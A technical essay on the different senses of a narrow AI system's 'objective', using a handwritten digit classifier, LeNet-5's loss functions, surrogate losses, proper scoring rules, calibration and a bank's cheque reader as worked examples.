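# What counts as the objective of a narrow AI system: the case of the digit classifier

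## What a digit classifier is, and what its objective can mean

A digit classifier is a computer program that takes an image of one handwritten digit and assigns it to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. Banks have used such programs to read the amounts on cheques, and post offices to read postcodes. Because the task is small and anyone can check the answers by eye, the program is a good test case for the word "objective", which causes trouble in discussions of much larger systems. People use the word for what the bank wants from the program, the program's task, the formula its developers used to train it, the score they judge it by, and what the finished program actually does. These can all differ, even in a program this simple.

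### From pixels to an answer

A digit classifier receives an image of a handwritten digit as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Images in MNIST, the standard public collection of handwritten digits, are 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high, so each becomes 784 numbers. The program feeds these into a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed transformation and passes the result on. The last layer has ten units, one per digit, and produces ten scores. For an image of a 7, the scores might be 0.90 for 7, 0.06 for 1, and a total of 0.04 for the other eight digits. A decision rule then turns the scores into an answer. Here the rule is to choose the digit with the highest score, so the program outputs 7.

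The network's ability to read digits lies in its weights. With random weights, its ten scores would be unrelated to the digit in the image. Training is the search for better weights, and *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes it in terms that still apply.

Developers start with a set of example images and attach a label to each, the answer recorded as correct. Learning from such pairs goes by the name of supervised learning. Next they choose a loss function, a formula that compares the network's output for one image with that image's label and returns a number, low for a good match and high for a bad one. Averaging over all $n$ training examples gives

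$$L(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(F(x_i, W),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ its label, $W$ the full set of weights, $F(x_i, W)$ the network's output and $\ell$ the loss function. If three images have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.7, the average is 1.0, and nearly all of it comes from one badly read image.

To lower the average, developers use gradient descent. For every weight, the training program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower $L$, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats:

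$$W \leftarrow W - \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

with $\varepsilon$ setting the size of the step. In a common variant the program updates the weights after each single example. The path is more jittery, but LeCun and colleagues report that on large, repetitive sets of examples it usually gets there considerably faster.

Little of this is specific to digits. If someone changed the labels so that every 7 was labeled 2, the same code would just as easily produce a program that classifies sevens as twos.

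A low average loss on the training images is also not what anyone is after. LeCun and colleagues call performance on the training set "of little interest" in practice; the relevant figure is the error rate in the field, where people will use the system. Since nobody can measure that in advance, developers estimate it on a test set, a batch of labelled images that took no part in the training. The estimate is only as good as the resemblance between the test images and the ones that will later turn up. The error rate on the test set usually exceeds the one on the training set, and the gap shrinks roughly as

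$$E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}} \approx k\left(\frac{h}{n}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $h$ is the network's effective capacity (loosely, how complicated a rule it can represent), $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and $k$ is a constant. Four times as many examples therefore cut the gap by somewhere between a half and three quarters. More capacity lowers the training error but widens the gap. For this reason developers often add a penalty to the average loss, one that grows when the weights allow very complicated rules, and training lowers the sum of the two. That sum is the training objective. No bank ever asked for a low-capacity network, yet the wish for one can be part of the formula.

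### Narrow systems, and general models that read digits

A digit classifier is a narrow AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system designed to perform "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", and gives chess and the classification of animal species as examples. Narrow systems can still be complex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for general-purpose AI, excludes self-driving cars from its scope because they are narrow systems. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, writes that such systems are also narrow in that they mostly handle passive tasks or, at most, active ones in a restricted setting. A digit classifier is passive in this sense because its answer does not affect which image it receives next.

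The boundary of narrow AI is open to dispute. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) classes even most foundation models (the large models behind today's chat systems) as narrow, on the ground that people must re-prompt or retrain them whenever the setting changes in a way that matters. The digit classifier is narrow under either definition. The definition from Bengio and colleagues is more useful here because it depends on what people designed the system to do, which is one of the things "objective" can mean.

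A general model can read digits too, but the user sets the task in a prompt and can change it from one minute to the next. Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026), in *MYOPIA*, showed 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, to three vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. They did not train the models for the task. Their prompt began "Classify the [object]. It should be only one of these classes", then listed the classes and asked for the class number alone. GPT-4o got 91.5 per cent right, Qwen-VL Max 94.4 and the much smaller LLaMA-3.2 11B 59.3. These are older models, and newer ones may well do better, but users still set the task in the same way. The wording of the prompt can matter a great deal. On traffic signs, Qwen-VL Max's accuracy ranged from about 6 to 47 per cent across ten phrasings of the same request, though Mesabah and colleagues suspect that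 the worst results came more from answers in the wrong format than from a failure to recognise the signs. Users can also put labelled examples in the prompt, as in *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026). Listing the classes in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will choose one of them. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) records answers from outside the list, including versions of "I don't know". The digit classifier cannot give such answers, because it is built with ten output units, one for each digit.

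### Five senses of "objective"

People decide nearly everything about the digit classifier before it receives its first cheque, but different people decide different parts and record their decisions in different places.

| Sense | In a bank's digit reader | Who sets it | Where to find it | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Cheaper cheque processing | The bank | Business case, contract, instructions for use | Costs stay where they were although the program works |
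| Task | The right one of ten answers for each image of a digit | The designers | The list of classes and the instructions to labellers | Images with no right answer among the ten, or a perfect reader that is no use to the bank |
| Training objective | Low average loss on the training images, plus any penalty | The developers | The training code | The formula's value keeps falling while errors on new images do not |
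| Evaluation measure | Share of test images that the program misreads | Whoever judges the system: developers, customer, benchmark organisers | The test plan and the reported results | A program with a fine score does badly at the bank |
| Learned rule | Whatever relation between pixels and answers the trained weights compute | Nobody directly | In the weights, as numbers | Well-chosen images on which its answers depart from the task |

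European law distinguishes an AI system's objectives from its intended purpose. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe these objectives as internal to the system, and the intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind for it. Whether the system fulfils that purpose depends partly on things outside it, such as the workflow around it. For example, even a flawless digit reader will save a bank nothing if its clerks still retype every amount.

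Developers can go wrong at this stage by writing down too little. *Learning by Design* (Enni and Assent, 2021) proposes eight questions for developers to answer in writing as they build a system, the first of which is "What is the model meant to achieve?" By the paper's standard, "detecting objects in images" may be too vague an answer, since it doesn't specify which objects, in which images, or for what purpose. "Reading digits" has the same problem, since it doesn't specify whose digits, on what paper, or what happens to the answer.

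The task of classifying digits is harder to define than it looks. Real digits come in strings, and a program has to cut the string into single characters before it can classify them. Sometimes it cuts in the wrong place. LeCun and colleagues ask whether the right half of a cut-up 4 should be labeled 1 or "noncharacter", and whether the right half of an 8 should be labeled 3. If the only permitted labels are the ten digits, there is no correct label for half a digit. More training won't fix this, because the problem is in the list of labels, and the person most likely to notice it is whoever labels the images.

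Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the training objective for image classification as a stand-in for what designers want. The objective is to misclassify as few images as possible in a given training set, while the designers want a model that classifies any image correctly. Rudner and Toner count this among the easier cases, in which a good enough stand-in is not hard to find. Developers also replace the number of misclassified images with a smooth loss, a second stand-in, because that number changes in whole steps and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly.

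The evaluation measure is different from the training objective, though people often confuse them, and for a digit reader the two usually improve together. Gradient descent adjusts the weights using only the training objective, whereas people use the test score to decide whether to keep the program. The bank could decide after training that a wrong first digit in an amount matters more than a wrong last one, and score the program accordingly. A program that had succeeded might then fail, even though its weights were the same. The distinction becomes less clear if developers try two hundred versions and keep the one with the best test score, because they have then in effect started to train on the test set.

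That leaves the learned rule, which nobody writes. Enni and Assent distinguish the learner, a program that people design, from the model that the learner produces out of the data; people design the model only indirectly. Examples alone leave the task under-specified, because many different rules can agree on every training image and part ways elsewhere. Enni and Assent mention a case from object recognition. Researchers had assumed that networks trained on ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs, recognise things by building up increasingly complex shapes, and experiments then revealed a bias towards texture. The labels and the code could not have settled the matter. Somebody had to test the trained networks. (Whether a network that computes such a rule has a goal in any fuller sense is another question.)

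Some of the confusion arises because other writers divide the senses of "objective" differently. Rudner and Toner use three levels: the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the stand-in built into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). Their scheme is good for spotting a bad stand-in, but it has no separate level for the evaluation measure and doesn't distinguish the bank's purpose from the designers' task. The European Commission uses the legal term "objective" in four of the five senses. Its explicit objectives, which a developer may encode as a cost function, match the training objective. Its implicit objectives, which an observer may deduce from behaviour, are close to the learned rule. Its example of an office assistant that should answer questions accurately and seldom fail combines a task with an evaluation measure.

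The sentence "its objective is to read digits", said of the bank's program, is true if "objective" means the task. It is false if "objective" means the bank's purpose, because the bank wants cheaper processing and would drop the digit reader if customers stopped writing cheques. Suppose the training images all came from people who write a 7 without a crossbar, and the bank then opens a branch where customers cross theirs. The program outputs 4 for many of the crossed sevens. Those 4s count as errors because the task is still to read digits. The sentence is false of the learned rule, which matches digit reading only for one style of handwriting. The average loss on the training images has not changed, and neither has the test error if the test images came from the same writers. The remedy is to add crossed sevens to both sets and train again, without changing the task.

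## How the loss function of LeNet-5 set the target of training

LeNet-5 is the digit-reading network that LeCun and colleagues describe in their 1998 paper. It misread fewer than one in a hundred MNIST test images, and banks across the United States used a cheque-reading system built around it. The paper gives two loss functions for the network. If training may adjust one more part of the network, a network that gives the same output for every image can achieve the lowest possible value of the first loss.

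### A perfect score for a network that cannot read

Instead of scores, LeNet-5 produces penalties, where a low number means a good match. Its layers turn an image $x$ into 84 numbers, $s_1(x)$ to $s_{84}(x)$. For each digit $k$ the network also stores a template, a list of 84 numbers that are all either $+1$ or $-1$. The penalty for digit $k$ is the squared distance between the two lists:

$$d_k(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{84}\big(s_m(x) - t_{km}\big)^2$$

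If the 84 numbers match the template for 4 exactly, the penalty for 4 is 0. If three of them are off by 1, the penalty is 3. The decision rule picks the digit with the lowest penalty.

The designers chose the templates by hand. Each one is a small stylised picture of its character in a grid 7 wide and 12 high. LeCun and colleagues concede that this is not particularly useful for isolated digits. They designed this part of the digit reader's output layer for a different task, recognising the full set of printable characters. In that set, a capital O and a zero look alike, so they get similar templates, and a later program can use the context to choose between them.

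The first loss function is the average penalty of the correct digit, where $y_i$ is the label of the $i$-th training image:

$$L_{\text{first}}(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{y_i}(x_i)$$

For each image of a 4, training with this loss function moves the 84 numbers the network computes closer to the template for 4. LeCun and colleagues call the function appropriate for most cases, and it is a reasonable choice when the templates are hand-made and fixed.

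Now suppose the developers let training adjust the templates as well. If all the weights that feed the 84 units are zero, only the constants in those units remain, and every image produces the same 84 numbers. If all ten templates equal those 84 numbers, all ten penalties are zero for every image. The average penalty of the correct digit is then zero too, which is the lowest possible value because a sum of squares cannot be negative. But all ten digits tie on every image, so if the decision rule breaks ties at random, it will be right about one time in ten.

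LeCun and colleagues call this solution trivial and "totally unacceptable", and refer to the effect as collapsing. It can't happen while the templates stay fixed, because fixed templates are some distance apart. If the templates for 4 and 9 differ in ten of their 84 places, a network that gave the same output for every image could put that output halfway between the two, but it would still incur a penalty of 10 on every 4 and every 9. The same formula stops being a usable loss when the designers let training adjust the templates too.

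Another fault of the first loss function, which appears even with fixed templates, is that it creates no competition between the classes. For example, an image of a 4 might have a penalty of 3 for the digit 4. If the penalty for 9 is 40, the program reads the image correctly, but if the penalty for 9 is 2, it reads the image as a 9. The loss is 3 in both cases because the formula contains only the penalty of the correct digit.

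The replacement adds a second term:

$$L_{\text{second}}(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[d_{y_i}(x_i) + \log\left(e^{-j} + \sum_{k=0}^{9} e^{-d_k(x_i)}\right)\right]$$

Here $j$ is a positive constant and the logarithm is natural. The new term falls when the penalties of the wrong digits rise, so training now pushes those up while it pulls the correct one down. With $j = 10$ and the other eight penalties at 40, the misread 4 (penalties of 3 for 4 and 2 for 9) now has a loss of 1.31, and the correctly read one (3 for 4 and 40 for 9) has a loss of about 0.001.

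The formula is less arbitrary than it looks. Turn the penalties into probabilities like this:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{-d_k}}{e^{-j} + \sum_{m=0}^{9} e^{-d_m}}$$

The ten probabilities add up to slightly less than 1. LeCun and colleagues assign the remainder, $e^{-j}$ divided by the same denominator, to an eleventh "rubbish" class for images that are not digits. The expression in the square brackets is minus the logarithm of the correct digit's probability, so minimising the second loss means making the recorded answer as probable as possible.

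The constant $j$ also limits how hard training pushes up the penalties of wrong digits. Suppose an image is far from every template, with penalties of 20 for the correct digit, 21 for one wrong digit and much more for the rest. Without the rubbish class, training would push up the wrong digit's penalty with a strength of 0.27, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With $j = 10$, the strength is about 0.00002, because nearly all the probability already belongs to the rubbish class, so training barely raises penalties that are already very large.

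What happens to the collapsed network? With all ten penalties at zero, its loss on every image is

$$0 + \log\left(e^{-j} + 10\right) \approx \log 10 \approx 2.30$$

The exact loss depends on $j$ but always lies between 2.30 and 2.40, while a network that reads well gets close to 0. The network that scored perfectly under the first loss now scores very badly, so training now favors keeping the templates apart. The value 2.30 is also a useful reference point, because it is the loss of any program that gives each of ten digits a probability of one tenth.

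*Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models* (2005) extends the lesson to systems that assign an "energy" to each pairing of an input with an answer, low for a good match, much as LeNet-5 assigns penalties. According to the paper, a loss function for such a system must have no trivial solution, such as giving every pairing the same energy. The paper notes that this collapse had already occurred in early attempts to combine neural networks with hidden Markov models, a statistical method for sequences such as speech.

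### Why training does not use the number of errors

One way to avoid these problems would be to train directly on the error rate, which is what people care about. The zero-one loss is 1 if the program's answer differs from the label and 0 if it matches, so its average over a set of images is the error rate. A collapsed network could not score well on this loss, because it would get nine in ten images wrong, for an average of 0.9.

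Gradient descent gets no information from the zero-one loss. Suppose a program misreads an image of a 4 because it gives 4 a probability of 0.48 and 9 a probability of 0.52. A small change to one weight might raise the 0.48 to 0.481, which is an improvement, but the answer is still 9 and the loss is still 1. The slope is zero for this weight and for nearly every other weight, on nearly every image. At the rare point where 4 overtakes 9, the loss jumps from 1 to 0 and has no slope. Frank (2025) notes in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that the derivative is zero wherever it is defined. Without a useful slope, training would have to search through combinations of right and wrong answers, which is impractical for a network with tens of thousands of weights.

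Developers minimise a smooth substitute for the error count, called a surrogate loss. The first LeNet-5 loss can be low even when the classifier makes many errors, so the next question is for which surrogates a low value reliably means few errors.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out how errors relate to substitute losses in two-class problems. If the classes are 4 and 9, the program can produce a single score, positive for 4 and negative for 9. The margin $\alpha$ is the score if the label is 4, and minus the score if the label is 9, so a positive margin means a right answer. A substitute loss is a function $\phi(\alpha)$, and it is consistent if driving its expected value toward its minimum always drives the error rate toward its minimum too. As Frank states their theorem, a convex loss (one whose graph never curves downwards)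 is consistent exactly when it has a well-defined slope at $\alpha = 0$ and that slope is negative.

When a classifier's output favors neither class ($\alpha = 0$), shifting it slightly toward the correct class must lower the loss. Two common losses meet this condition. At zero, the hinge loss, $\max(1-\alpha, 0)$, has a slope of $-1$, and the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$, has a slope of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$.

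One loss function that fails is $\max(-\alpha, 0)$, which is zero for a right answer and grows with the size of a wrong score. A program that gives every image a score of exactly 0 gets a perfect loss of 0, which is the same collapse as in LeNet-5. The function's graph also has a corner at zero, so it has no single slope there.

With ten digits, the theorem must cover more than two classes. *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk* (2016) uses a multiclass condition under which outputs that rank a less probable digit first cannot reach the lowest expected loss for an image. A substitute loss is consistent for the error rate if and only if it meets this condition for every possible set of true label probabilities.

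These guarantees are weaker than they may sound. They concern the expected loss over all the images that could ever turn up, and the best of all conceivable rules. A real network can represent only some rules, and its training set is finite. The guarantees also leave open how quickly errors fall as the loss falls, and here the losses differ. Suppose a program's expected loss is 0.0002 above the lowest possible. With the hinge loss, its error rate is then at most 0.02 percentage points above the lowest possible. With the logistic loss the general bound involves a square root, and the same shortfall guarantees only that the error rate is within 2 percentage points. (Frank cites a proof that smooth, strictly convex losses of this type cannot do better than a square root in general.)

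The result is better for most digits, because most are unambiguous. If every image has one certain answer, Frank's bounds give an excess error rate of at most 1.44 times the excess logistic loss. A simpler argument gives the same number for ten classes. When a program misreads an image, it gives some wrong digit at least as much probability as the right one. The right digit's probability is therefore at most one half, and the error adds at least 0.693, minus the logarithm of one half, to the total loss. If the average loss on a set of images is 0.01, the program has misread at most 1.44 per cent of them. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, mentions such bounds as the naive alternative to the sharper theorem. The first LeNet-5 loss has no such bound, since it can be 0 while nine answers in ten are wrong.

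### One image, two readings

Consistency concerns only which digit a program ranks first. Suppose 70 per cent of readers call an image a 4, 30 per cent call it a 9, and the label comes from a reader picked at random. Losses that agree on ranking 4 first can still differ in the probabilities the program should report to make the expected loss as low as possible.

Four losses give three different answers. For a program that reports probabilities $p_k$, with $t_k$ equal to 1 for the labelled digit and 0 for the other nine, they are:

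- Zero-one loss: 1 if the most probable digit is not the label, otherwise 0.
- Cross-entropy: $-\log p_{\text{label}}$, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label.
- Squared error: $\sum_k (p_k - t_k)^2$.
- Absolute error: $\sum_k |p_k - t_k|$.

The expected loss is the loss if the label turns out to be 4, times 0.7, plus the loss if it turns out to be 9, times 0.3. For a report of 0.99 for 4 and 0.01 for 9, the cross-entropy is 0.010 in the first case and 4.605 in the second, which gives an expected value of 1.389. The same sum for other reports gives this table:

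| Reported probability of 4 and of 9 | Zero-one loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.685 | 0.492 | 0.992 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.3 | **0.611** | **0.420** | 0.840 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.389 | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.3 | infinite | 0.600 | **0.600** |

The expected loss in the zero-one column stays at 0.3 as long as the program ranks 4 highest, and would be 0.7 if it ranked 9 highest, so the program only has to answer "4" to minimize it. Cross-entropy and squared error are both lowest when the reported probabilities match the readers' votes. Absolute error is lowest when the program is certain the digit is a 4, even though three in ten readers disagree.

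The result for cross-entropy takes a few lines to derive. Let $q$ be the true probability of a 4 and $p$ the reported one. The expected loss is

$$C(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and its slope is

$$C'(p) = -\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $q(1-p) = (1-q)p$, and hence $p = q$. The second derivative, $q/p^2 + (1-q)/(1-p)^2$, is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum.

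With ten digits instead of two, the expected cross-entropy loss of a report exceeds the minimum by $\sum_k q_k \log(q_k/p_k)$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. For squared error, the excess is the squared distance between them, $\sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2$. In the example, reporting 0.99 and 0.01 adds 0.778 to the expected loss under cross-entropy and 0.168 under squared error. The two losses share a target, but cross-entropy penalizes false certainty far more heavily. It becomes infinite if the report gives zero probability to a digit that turns out to be the label.

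Absolute error behaves differently from squared error because it is lowest at the median, while squared error is lowest at the mean. The tutorial *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) gives this standard result for predicting quantities. For example, if seven of ten readers vote "4", coded as 1, and three vote "9", coded as 0, the mean is 0.7 and the median is 1. With ten digits, the expected absolute error is $2 - 2\sum_k q_k p_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability that the digit is $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the classifier reports for it. This error is lowest when all the reported probability is on the most likely digit.

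A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the reported probabilities are the true ones. *V-ECE* (2026) gives the usual formal version. For true probabilities $v$ and any report $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim v}\big[\ell(u,Y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim v}\big[\ell(v,Y)\big]$$

and the loss is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $u = v$. Cross-entropy and squared error are strictly proper. Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly so, because the honest report ties with a great many others. Absolute error is not proper at all. It does still put the right digit on top, so it can serve a developer who has no use for the probabilities.

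The second LeNet-5 loss is cross-entropy with eleven classes, one of which never occurs among the labels. It requires accurate probabilities, whereas the task requires only the right digit. A program that answers "4" to every image like the one above gives the best possible answer, but it can still score poorly if its probabilities are wrong. No program can bring the expected loss on such images below 0.611, a minimum set by the handwriting and the people who read it.

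### How much the choice matters in practice

The choice between squared error and cross-entropy makes very little difference to accuracy on clean, familiar digits. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the two losses when developers trained nearly all classification networks with cross-entropy. They trained networks from the literature five times with each loss, keeping the published settings except for the step size and, on problems with 42 or more classes, the scale of the loss. Squared error did as well or better on 22 of 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. On MNIST, both losses gave 97.7 per cent accuracy.

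Cross-entropy's clearest win was on ImageNet, where the EfficientNet network reached 77.0 per cent accuracy with cross-entropy and 74.6 with squared error. On the same photographs, an older network, ResNet-50, reached 76.1 per cent with cross-entropy and 76.2 with squared error. The published settings had all been tuned for cross-entropy, so the comparison if anything favoured it. Hui and Belkin concluded that there was little compelling evidence, empirical or theoretical, for a clear advantage of cross-entropy. They also noted that researchers a generation earlier had preferred the hinge loss to squared error on similar intuitions, and that a 2002 thesis had found the two essentially equivalent.

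The result comes with a technical condition. Networks usually end with a softmax, a step that turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, as in the LeNet-5 formula above. Hui and Belkin had to remove it for squared error because it seemed to hold training back. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) supplies a reason, at least for an idealised model. With a softmax in place, the equation that governs how fast the correct class's probability $p$ grows carries an extra factor under squared error:

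$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten digits, and a network that starts at one tenth for each, the factor is 0.1, so learning begins at a tenth of the speed. The factor is never above 0.28, and if the correct digit's probability falls to 0.01 it drops to 0.011. A network that is confidently wrong therefore learns most slowly from exactly the images it most needs to learn from. Larger steps can make up for a constant factor, but not for one that shrinks when the error is worst. So two losses with the same minimum can differ a good deal in how easily training reaches it.

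Without the softmax, the network's ten outputs no longer have to lie between 0 and 1 or add up to 1. They are therefore not strictly probabilities and, according to the 2026 paper, cannot be scored with cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin left the quality of probabilities out of their study because they considered a correct answer more important in many practical settings.

They set aside calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with a probability of 70 per cent are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by their probability and averages the gap between the stated probability and the share that is right.

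A proper loss guarantees calibration only in the ideal case. If the ambiguous image occurs once in the training set, with the label 4, the cross-entropy on that example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to 4. This is 0.357 at a probability of 0.7, 0.010 at 0.99, and zero at 1, so the training loss is lowest for a network that assigns 4 a probability of 1. The network will output 0.7 only if it treats many similar images alike and their labels are mixed. A network flexible enough to memorise each image separately can reach a lower training loss by being overconfident.

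*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) argues that with little data, training ends far from the ideal described by the theory of cross-entropy. The paper proposes another strictly proper loss with the same ideal target and reports better calibration on small training sets. Two losses can therefore have the same ideal program and still produce different programs from the same few thousand images.

The penalty on the weights also helps set the target of training. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) studies the most common penalty, the sum of the squared weights, in problems with two classes, and gives a guarantee on a smoothed version of calibration error for training with it. This makes intuitive sense, since extreme probabilities usually need large weights, which the penalty discourages. The penalty may thus improve the probabilities,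 whether or not anyone intended it to.

Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, tested several losses on real digits. The study was small, with one independent researcher, 1,797 digit images and five training runs per loss. With correct labels, cross-entropy reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, and three new losses, two of them strictly proper, reached 96.7 per cent. On a test set of about 360 images, the difference is one or two digits, well within the variation between runs. Sarkar does not claim that the new losses are better in general.

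The differences became large when Sarkar corrupted the training labels. In one experiment, he replaced 40 per cent of them with random wrong digits and left the test labels correct.

| Loss used in training | Accuracy on correctly labelled test images | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.5% | 0.391 |
| Absolute error | 92.6% | 0.028 |

The accuracies are close, but the calibration error is fourteen times as high with cross-entropy. This is surprising at first, since cross-entropy is the proper loss.

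The 4-or-9 arithmetic suggests an explanation. In the spoiled training set, an image of a 4 carries the label 4 with a probability of 0.6, and each of the nine other labels with a probability of about 0.044. A network that minimises a proper loss should output those probabilities. It would answer 4 with a confidence of only about 60 per cent, but when tested on correct labels it would be right far more often than that. The measured calibration error of 0.391 is consistent with this, because in a network with an accuracy of 91.5 per cent, overconfidence can account for at most 0.085 of the error, so more than three quarters of it must be under-confidence. Absolute error, by contrast, is lowest when the network is certain of the most likely digit, which in this experiment was still the correct one.

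If that reading is right, cross-entropy worked as intended and produced a fair description of bad labels. Absolute error did better because it is insensitive to the kind of damage Sarkar introduced, but it isn't preferable everywhere. On the ambiguous image, where the disagreement is real, the same insensitivity produces false certainty, and losses of this type can also have trouble fitting the training data.

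Accuracy also depends on how the labels are corrupted. When Sarkar instead changed 40 per cent of the labels to the next digit up, so that every mislabelled 4 was labelled 5, accuracy with cross-entropy fell to 69.8 per cent. The wrong labels for each digit now all named the same digit, and correct labels outnumbered them by only 60 to 40. The three new losses averaged about 73 per cent, though results varied widely between runs.

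A low calibration error can also be a bad sign. In another of Sarkar's experiments, on artificial data with ten classes of very unequal size in the training set, cross-entropy and the three new losses each gave an accuracy of around 16 per cent and a small calibration error. The networks assigned nearly equal probabilities to all ten classes. The collapsed LeNet-5 would also have a low calibration error on a balanced test set, because it would give each digit a probability of one tenth and each digit would be right one time in ten.

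Proper losses avoid this problem. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) explains that the expected value of a proper loss is the sum of calibration error and a refinement term, which depends on how well the outputs separate the classes. The collapsed network has a calibration error of zero, so its entire loss of 2.30 comes from the refinement term.

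For ordinary networks with ordinary labels, accuracy and calibration seem to improve together. An influential 2017 paper reported that more accurate image classifiers were worse calibrated, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) could not reproduce that finding with a similar set of networks. Across a much broader set, it found that higher accuracy went with lower calibration error. These networks differed in design and training method, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of the loss.

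Developers can also repair the probabilities after training. *V-ECE* uses this idea to measure calibration. It fits a second, small program that predicts the label from the classifier's ten probabilities, and it defines the calibration error as the resulting drop in loss. If a classifier reports 0.99 and 0.01 on a large group of images for which 0.7 and 0.3 would be right, the second program can learn to make that correction, and the cross-entropy on that group falls by 0.778.

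The simplest such repair is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one constant before the softmax. For example, dividing by 5.4 turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.7 and 0.3. Real images differ in how far off their probabilities are, so developers choose the constant that gives the lowest loss on a separate batch of labelled images. The scaling keeps the ten digits in the same order, so the program gives the same answer for every image and its error rate does not change.

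## The cheque reader: from a bank's aim to a decision about each digit

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a forerunner of LeNet-5 that read the digits of American postal codes. The researchers trained it on 7,291 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and tested it on another 2,007. The loss was squared error, with a high target for the correct digit's output and a low one for the other nine. The trained network misread 102 of the test digits, or 5.0 per cent.

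That would be a poor result for a program that had to answer every time, but this one could reject an image, giving no answer and passing it to a person. According to the 1989 paper, users usually care less about the raw error rate than about how many images the program must reject to reach a given accuracy. The program rejected an image when its two highest outputs were too close together. To reach a 1 per cent error rate on the digits it still answered, it had to reject 12.1 per cent of the test set, or about 243 digits. Had it answered them, it would have misread roughly 84 and read the other 159 correctly.

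The researchers chose the cut-off using the test set, as they point out, so the same cut-off might well have given an error rate above 1 per cent on fresh mail. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, another of the group's papers from that year, reports a different network that reached 1 per cent by rejecting about 9 per cent of the postal digits. People added the 1 per cent target and the option of rejecting an image after training, and neither is part of the squared-error formula.

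### From cheaper processing to a penalty for each character

Banks spend a lot of time and money on verifying the amounts on cheques, and even partial automation would save them a good deal. In their 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues give the point at which the bank considered an automatic reader economically viable. It should read half of the cheques with less than 1 per cent error, and human operators would deal with the rest. They write such a result as 50 per cent correct, 49 per cent rejected and 1 per cent wrong. In that notation the 1 per cent is a share of all cheques, so nearly 2 per cent of the amounts that the machine supplies may be wrong. (For the postal digits above, it was a share of the answered digits only.)

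The bank's threshold concerns whole cheques, while LeNet-5 scores one character at a time, and something drops out at each step between the two.

To save the bank money, the system has to determine the amount of each cheque. The amount is written twice, in numerals and in words. For simplicity and speed, the developers had the system read only the numerals, so it cannot check one against the other as a careful clerk could.

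Then the program has to find the numerals. A cheque also bears a date and a cheque number, and sometimes a "not to exceed" amount. Business cheques are mostly machine-printed, so their amounts are easy to read, but they have no standard layout, so the amounts can be hard to find. On personal cheques, the amount is easier to find but harder to read. If the program picks out the date by mistake, even a flawless digit reader will give the bank the date instead of the amount.

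Next, the program cuts the string into pieces of ink and considers the possible ways of grouping them into characters. LeNet-5 scores each group separately, giving a penalty for each class. In this system it has 95 classes for the printable characters and one for rubbish. The penalties depend only on the image of that group, not on the neighbouring characters or the amount of money at stake. Suppose the right-hand stroke of a 4 has come loose. The two halves might look like an L and a 1, with a penalty of 1 each, while the whole character has a penalty of 3 as a 4. "L1" then has the lower total. The program recovers the 4 only because a later step discards every string that is not a well-formed amount. That step can't correct a 4 misread as a 9, because both digits give well-formed amounts.

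The last step is the loss on single characters. A 4 misread as a 9 counts the same in the thousands column as in the cents, and five misread digits count the same whether they are on one cheque or spread across five.

For the bank, the difference between one spoiled cheque and five is large. LeNet-5 misread 0.95 per cent of the MNIST test digits. If it read the digits on cheques equally well, and if its errors were independent of each other, it would get all five digits of an amount right with a probability of

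$$(1 - 0.0095)^5 \approx 0.953$$

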